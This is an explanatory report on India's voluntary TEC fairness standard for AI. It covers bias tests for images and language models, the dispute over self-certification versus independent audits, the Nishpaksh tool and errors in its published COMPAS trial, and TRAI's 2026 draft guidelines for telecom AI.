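TEC's list of data types includes text and images, but Agarwal and Nene confirm that the standard's procedure is limited to tabular data and supervised learning. IIIT-Delhi, the university that hosts Nishpaksh, says the tool has the same limits and leaves other data types to future versions.

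To calculate the metrics, testers need to know which group each case belongs to and whether its outcome was favourable. The phone operator's table has columns for both, but photographs don't come labelled by gender, and a chatbot's reply is neither an approval nor a refusal. Most of the additional tests that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2025 are methods that other researchers had already developed.

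### Testing images

One of the proposed methods turns images into a table. Suppose the phone operator uses a model that compares an applicant's selfie with the photograph on an identity card. The assessor first records the gender and age group of the person in each training image, along with features of the picture such as lighting and camera angle. Next, the assessor counts the images in each group. If there are 3,500 men and 1,500 women, women are under-represented. The assessor then compares the other columns, and might find that most of the women's photographs were taken in poor light, which could teach the model to associate darkness with women.

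If the assessor makes a similar table for the test images and adds a column for the model's decisions, they can also calculate the ordinary fairness metrics. For example, if the model correctly matches 98% of genuine male applicants and 93% of genuine female ones, the equal opportunity difference is -0.05. Much of the existing procedure could therefore work for a face-matching system if someone labels the images.

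Labelling is the weak point, because people may disagree about the age or ethnicity of a stranger in a photograph. According to the 2025 paper, a broad label such as "non-white" also hides differences within a group.

Another method compares datasets. The assessor tests a model on images from a source other than its training data, and a large drop in accuracy suggests that the model learned peculiarities of the original collection. Researchers can also train a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If it succeeds often, the datasets have distinctive features, such as a common camera angle. The proposal also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. An assessor could use one to see whether a face-matching model was relying on the face or on a headscarf.

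### Testing text and language models

Many language systems represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The Word Embedding Association Test measures whether these vectors link, for example, certain jobs with men. It works as follows:

1. The assessor chooses two lists of jobs, such as "engineer" and "programmer" in one and "nurse" and "teacher" in the other, plus a list of male words and a list of female words.
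2. For each job, the assessor calculates its average similarity to the male words and subtracts its average similarity to the female words. If "engineer" has averages of 0.40 and 0.30, its result is 0.10. If "nurse" has 0.25 and 0.40, its result is -0.15.
3. The assessor averages the results for each list of jobs and takes the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation across all the jobs gives an effect size, with 0 meaning no difference.
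4. The assessor shuffles the jobs between the two lists many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

A related test places the words in neutral sentences, since a word's meaning depends on its context. Both tests can reveal stereotypes in the vectors, but they don't show that a system built on those vectors makes unfair decisions.

To test for gender bias with a gender-swapped test set, the assessor makes a second copy of a set of texts, changes "he" to "she" and so on, and runs the system on both copies. According to the 2025 paper, an unbiased model should perform equally well on the two. Equal accuracy can hide bias, though, because the swap could turn ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. Counting every changed answer would catch this. The method also needs adapting for Indian languages. Hindi uses the same pronoun for "he"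 and "she" and often marks gender on the verb. To look for caste bias, an assessor might swap surnames instead.

For large language models, the proposal includes tests of a model's written output. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT associated leadership more with men than with women in letters of recommendation. To repeat such a test, an assessor would request letters for men and women with identical careers, then use another model to rate the letters' tone or count words associated with each gender. An assessor with access to the tested model's internal probabilities could also compare the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she".

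The 2025 paper reports no experiments with these methods, sets no thresholds and does not explain how the results would enter the Fairness Score. Effect sizes from the word-association test can be as large as 2, so a tolerance of 0.1 would mean something quite different for them than it does for approval rates. These tests also mainly cover gender, and a standard for India would need versions for caste, religion and region.

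It is uncertain whether TEC has revised the standard since then. Agarwal and Nene wrote in 2025 that work to extend it to images, text and language models was under way. A notice dated 17 April 2026 in The Gazette of India (2026) gives official status to two other TEC documents, including a 2025 standard for databases of AI incidents. The notice does not mention the fairness standard, but this does not rule out a revision.

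## Who certifies a system, and how the standard has been used

The phone operator can apply the standard to its own model or bring in an independent auditor. OpenGov Asia describes the standard as a tool for checking risks in a self-assessment, and as third-party assurance when an independent auditor applies it. In self-certification, the developer or user of a system declares that it has passed, while in third-party certification an auditor assesses the system separately and issues a certificate. Because the standard is voluntary, the operator may also do neither.

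### What each kind of certification needs

Self-certification is easier to arrange because the operator already has the training table, the model and staff who know what each column means, and no customer data has to leave the company. The operator also needs someone who can choose and calculate the metrics, and a report that records the groups, limits and results.

Outsiders see only what the operator publishes, so the operator could test the model several times and report only the best result. Suppose the true gap in approval rates between men and women is 13 percentage points and the limit is 10. A fresh sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women has about a 9% chance of showing a gap within the limit. If the operator draws ten such samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%, and a declaration based on a passing sample would contain no false numbers.

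Most of this problem goes away if an auditor draws one sample and has to report it. To test the model, the auditor needs to submit cases and see the decisions, but does not need the model's code. The cases must come with correct answers and protected attributes. The auditor also needs the operator's dated record of its metrics and limits, and enough knowledge of the telecom business to question them.

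An audit has its own weaknesses. The operator would probably pay the auditor, and could switch to a more lenient one. The certificate covers only the version of the model the auditor tested, so it is weak evidence about the fairness of an update released the following month. A developer may also withhold the training data. In their 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that, for some uses, the law could require developers to share this data with the certifying agency.

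### The dispute over auditors

Agarwal and colleagues asked in the same paper whether anyone should accept a developer's own claim of fairness. They wanted a designated agency to issue certificates, partly because many organizations that buy AI products lack the resources or knowledge to test them. They compared this to website security, where designated agencies audit sites against accepted benchmarks such as the OWASP Top 10, a public list of common security risks. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a fairness auditor first has to decide which groups and metrics matter, while a security auditor looks for much the same flaws on every site.

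In *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023), BSA argued against outside auditors. According to BSA, TEC anticipated in the draft that regulators in some sectors might require companies to obtain certificates from third-party auditors. BSA thought this would undermine the plan for a voluntary and flexible framework. A regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory, without any change to its text, by requiring the certificate.

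BSA mainly argued that auditors had no agreed criteria to work with. It quoted Andrew Grotto, a Stanford academic and former White House cyber official, who had called the AI audit ecosystem "immature, at best" in November 2022. BSA also said that AI auditors, unlike auditors in other fields, had no professional body to train or govern them. It expected audits to vary widely in quality, probably in line with their price, and worried that audit firms might misuse sensitive personal data that companies had shared with them. It asked TEC to endorse self-assessment instead.

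The lack of agreed criteria is as much a problem for self-assessment as for outside audits, because the company that built a system has no better criteria than an auditor would. The lack of an auditing profession is a stronger objection to outside audits, since a certificate is worth little if anyone can call themselves an auditor. TEC could address this problem by accrediting auditors and checking their work, which would take money and staff.

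The privacy risk depends on what the auditor receives. An auditor can calculate all four metrics in the phone-contract example from eight counts, such as the number of creditworthy women whom the model approved. The operator could hand over these counts without revealing anything about an individual. But the auditor could then check only the arithmetic and would have to trust the counts. To check the counts, the auditor could inspect a sample of records at the operator's office.

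NASSCOM proposed that bias testing should include obscuring information that could identify people. This would reduce the harm from a leak, but it could also remove the surnames an auditor might use to check for caste bias. The auditor could ask the operator to replace each surname with a code for its likely caste group before sharing the data, though some of the codes would be wrong.

The product label NASSCOM suggested would give end users some of the information that sellers have, but the Fairness Score alone would be a poor label. A customer who saw the phone operator's score of 0.90 would not learn that the model fails the 2022 cut-off for gender. A more useful label would give the index for each protected attribute, the date, the version and the name of the tester.

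### TEC's agreements with universities

On 3 November 2023, four months after releasing the standard, TEC signed an agreement with the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi (IIIT-Delhi). OpenGov Asia reports that they would create tools to assess bias risks and a framework to evaluate and certify the fairness and reliability of AI systems. The university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence was to lead the work. The partners still planned to build a certification framework, which suggests that the standard had not settled every practical question about certificates.

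TEC signed a similar agreement with Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham (Amrita University) on 14 February 2024, with Avinash Agarwal signing for TEC. According to the university's *Amrita and Telecommunication Engineering Centre Join Hands* (2024), the agreement was also meant to produce tools for assessing bias risks. It led instead to TRACK-LLM, a framework for testing large language models and the applications that companies build on them. In October 2024 the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, chose TRACK-LLM as one of eight responsible-AI projects from more than 2,000 proposals.

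TRACK-LLM could eventually cover some of the systems that the fairness standard leaves out, but it has a different purpose. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *TRACK-LLM* says the framework will evaluate traceability, transparency, risk assessment, understanding of context and validation of knowledge, and does not list fairness between groups as a separate item. The university says the project is still under development and warns readers not to treat it as regulatory certification.

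TEC has also begun work on qualities of AI systems other than fairness. The article *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development* mentions a TEC proposal for voluntary standards on the robustness of AI in telecom networks, which was open for comment until 15 December 2024. The article also mentions another agreement, this one with the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune.

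### Nishpaksh

The clearest result of the IIIT-Delhi agreement is Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial"), a tool that takes the user through all three steps of the standard and produces a report for self-certification or an outside audit. Prakash and colleagues described it in January 2026, in work funded by IndiaAI.

Free tools for measuring fairness already existed, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which offers more than seventy metrics and nine methods for reducing bias. Prakash and colleagues argue that such tools do not follow a national certification standard or produce the reports it requires. An auditor could calculate the same metrics with IBM's tool and fill in TEC's template by hand, so Nishpaksh mainly saves work and makes reports more uniform.

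It also logs the user's choices and saves intermediate results. These records could help an auditor find out whether a company had tested a model ten times and reported only the best result, provided the company could not delete the earlier sessions.

### The COMPAS trial

Prakash and colleagues tried the tool on the COMPAS data, a set of American criminal records that researchers often use to study bias. COMPAS is a score that courts and prisons in some states use to predict whether a person will reoffend, and the data shows whether each person did so within two years. The data has no information on caste or Indian regions, so the trial could not test the features that Prakash and colleagues present as specific to India.

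The researchers trained three logistic regressions, which are simple models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They trained the "fair" baseline under a constraint meant to equalize the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The other two had no such constraint, and one used features related to race while the other used features related to gender.

The table gives the published results. Normalized disparate impact is disparate impact minus 1, so the ideal value of every metric is 0.

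| Metric | "Fair" baseline | Race-biased model | Gender-biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | -0.287 |
| Normalized disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | -0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | -0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | -0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

Prakash and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the baseline is close to parity and the other two models are noticeably worse. The baseline is further from 0 than the race-biased model on all five metrics. Its statistical parity difference is almost twice a limit of 0.1, although the training constraint should have brought it close to 0.

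One possible explanation is that the columns compare different groups. The paper does not specify whether the baseline figures compare races or sexes. If they compare men with women, the baseline should be compared with the gender-biased model, and it does better than that model on four of the five metrics. But a gap of 18.7 percentage points would still be large for a model described as fair, and the figures would not show how the baseline treats race.

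The equalized odds figures are wrong under the paper's own definition. Equalized odds is the sum of the absolute values of two gaps, so it can't be smaller than either. Yet the baseline's equalized odds is 0.176, while its true positive gap (the equal opportunity difference) is 0.226. The other two columns have the same error. The published figures are actually the absolute values of the average odds differences. Recalculating from the other rows gives 0.352, 0.148 and 0.546, twice the published values. The error could change a verdict, because with a limit of 0.1 the race-biased model passes at the published 0.074 but fails at the recalculated 0.148.

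It is also unclear which prediction counts as favourable. The researchers code reoffending as 1 and not reoffending as 0, but their formulas treat 1 as the favourable outcome, which would make a prediction of reoffending the good result. They may have reversed the labels before calculating the metrics, though they do not mention it. Counting the opposite prediction as favourable would change the baseline's normalized disparate impact from 0.753 to about -0.25, and its equal opportunity difference from 0.226 to about -0.13.

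### Scoring the three models

Prakash and colleagues give no Bias Index or Fairness Score for any model in their text or table, although they present the trial as a demonstration of standardized fairness scores. The table has enough data to calculate both the 2022 version of the Bias Index, which is based on ideal values, and the Nishpaksh paper's version, which is based on the baseline model. The results below use the statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds differences.

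| Model | Bias Index from ideal values | Bias Index from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair" baseline | 0.198 | 0 |
| Race-biased model | 0.092 | 0.107 |
| Gender-biased model | 0.312 | 0.510 |

With the 2022 cut-off of 0.1, the two versions give opposite verdicts on two of the three models. The baseline fails under the 2022 version, which measures from the ideal values, but gets a perfect result under the Nishpaksh version, which compares it with itself. The race-biased model passes under the 2022 version but fails under the Nishpaksh version, partly because it is fairer than the baseline. The gender-biased model fails under both.

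The phone operator could exploit this when certifying its own model, for example by using last year's equally biased model as the baseline. No one would notice unless the certificate identified the baseline and gave its metrics.

These faults are in the published paper, but the software may calculate the index differently. IIIT-Delhi has made the source code public, so an auditor can check. Until someone does, an auditor who uses Nishpaksh should recalculate the metrics from the raw counts and use the ideal values for the Bias Index. The audit report should include the counts so that a buyer can repeat the calculation.

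The trial is also relevant to the dispute over outside audits. Anyone could have found the error in equalized odds by comparing two rows of the table, but it still appeared in a paper by specialists, one of whom had helped devise the scores. A second assessor with no stake in the result might well have caught it.

### Evidence of use

As of December 2026, there is no known accredited auditor, public certificate or published rating under the standard. Some companies may have used it without saying so, since they can assess their own systems and have little reason to publish a poor result.

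Other signs also suggest that use is limited. Prakash and colleagues wrote in January 2026, two and a half years after the standard's release, that practical tools for applying it were still largely absent. On AIKosh, the government's platform for AI resources, Nishpaksh has 1,100 views but only four downloads. It has the most views of the twelve tools listed there, while a more general toolkit for fairness and bias has 17 downloads from 125 views. These figures exclude anyone who got the code from GitHub, where developers would be more likely to look for it. They suggest some curiosity about the tool, but are weak evidence of how many assessments people have completed.

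### TRAI's draft guidelines of 2026

A requirement from the telecom regulator, TRAI, could change this. On 30 October 2026, TRAI released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services, with comments due by 27 November. According to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), TRAI wants to apply the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the central government released in February 2026, consistently across the sector. The governance guidelines' seven principles include "fairness & equity".

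The proposals reported in the press mainly concern responsibility and risk. According to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*, telecom companies would have to adopt board-approved AI policies, classify their AI systems by risk and report serious incidents. TRAI had not yet specified the reporting deadlines. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) adds that companies such as Airtel and Jio would be directly answerable for failures of their AI, including AI bought from vendors.

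These reports do not show whether TRAI's draft mentions TEC 57050:2023 or requires fairness tests. Under a general principle of fairness, companies could use another method or write a policy without measuring anything. TRAI could also classify systems by risk without using TEC's questionnaire, since a telecom regulator may be more concerned about network failures than biased decisions.

The proposal to make buyers responsible for their vendors' AI could still create demand for the standard. If the phone operator were buying its deposit model and would have to answer for the model's mistakes, it would have good reason to ask the vendor for a fairness report before signing the contract. The operator would also need to test the model on its own applicants, because the vendor's report might cover customers in another country.
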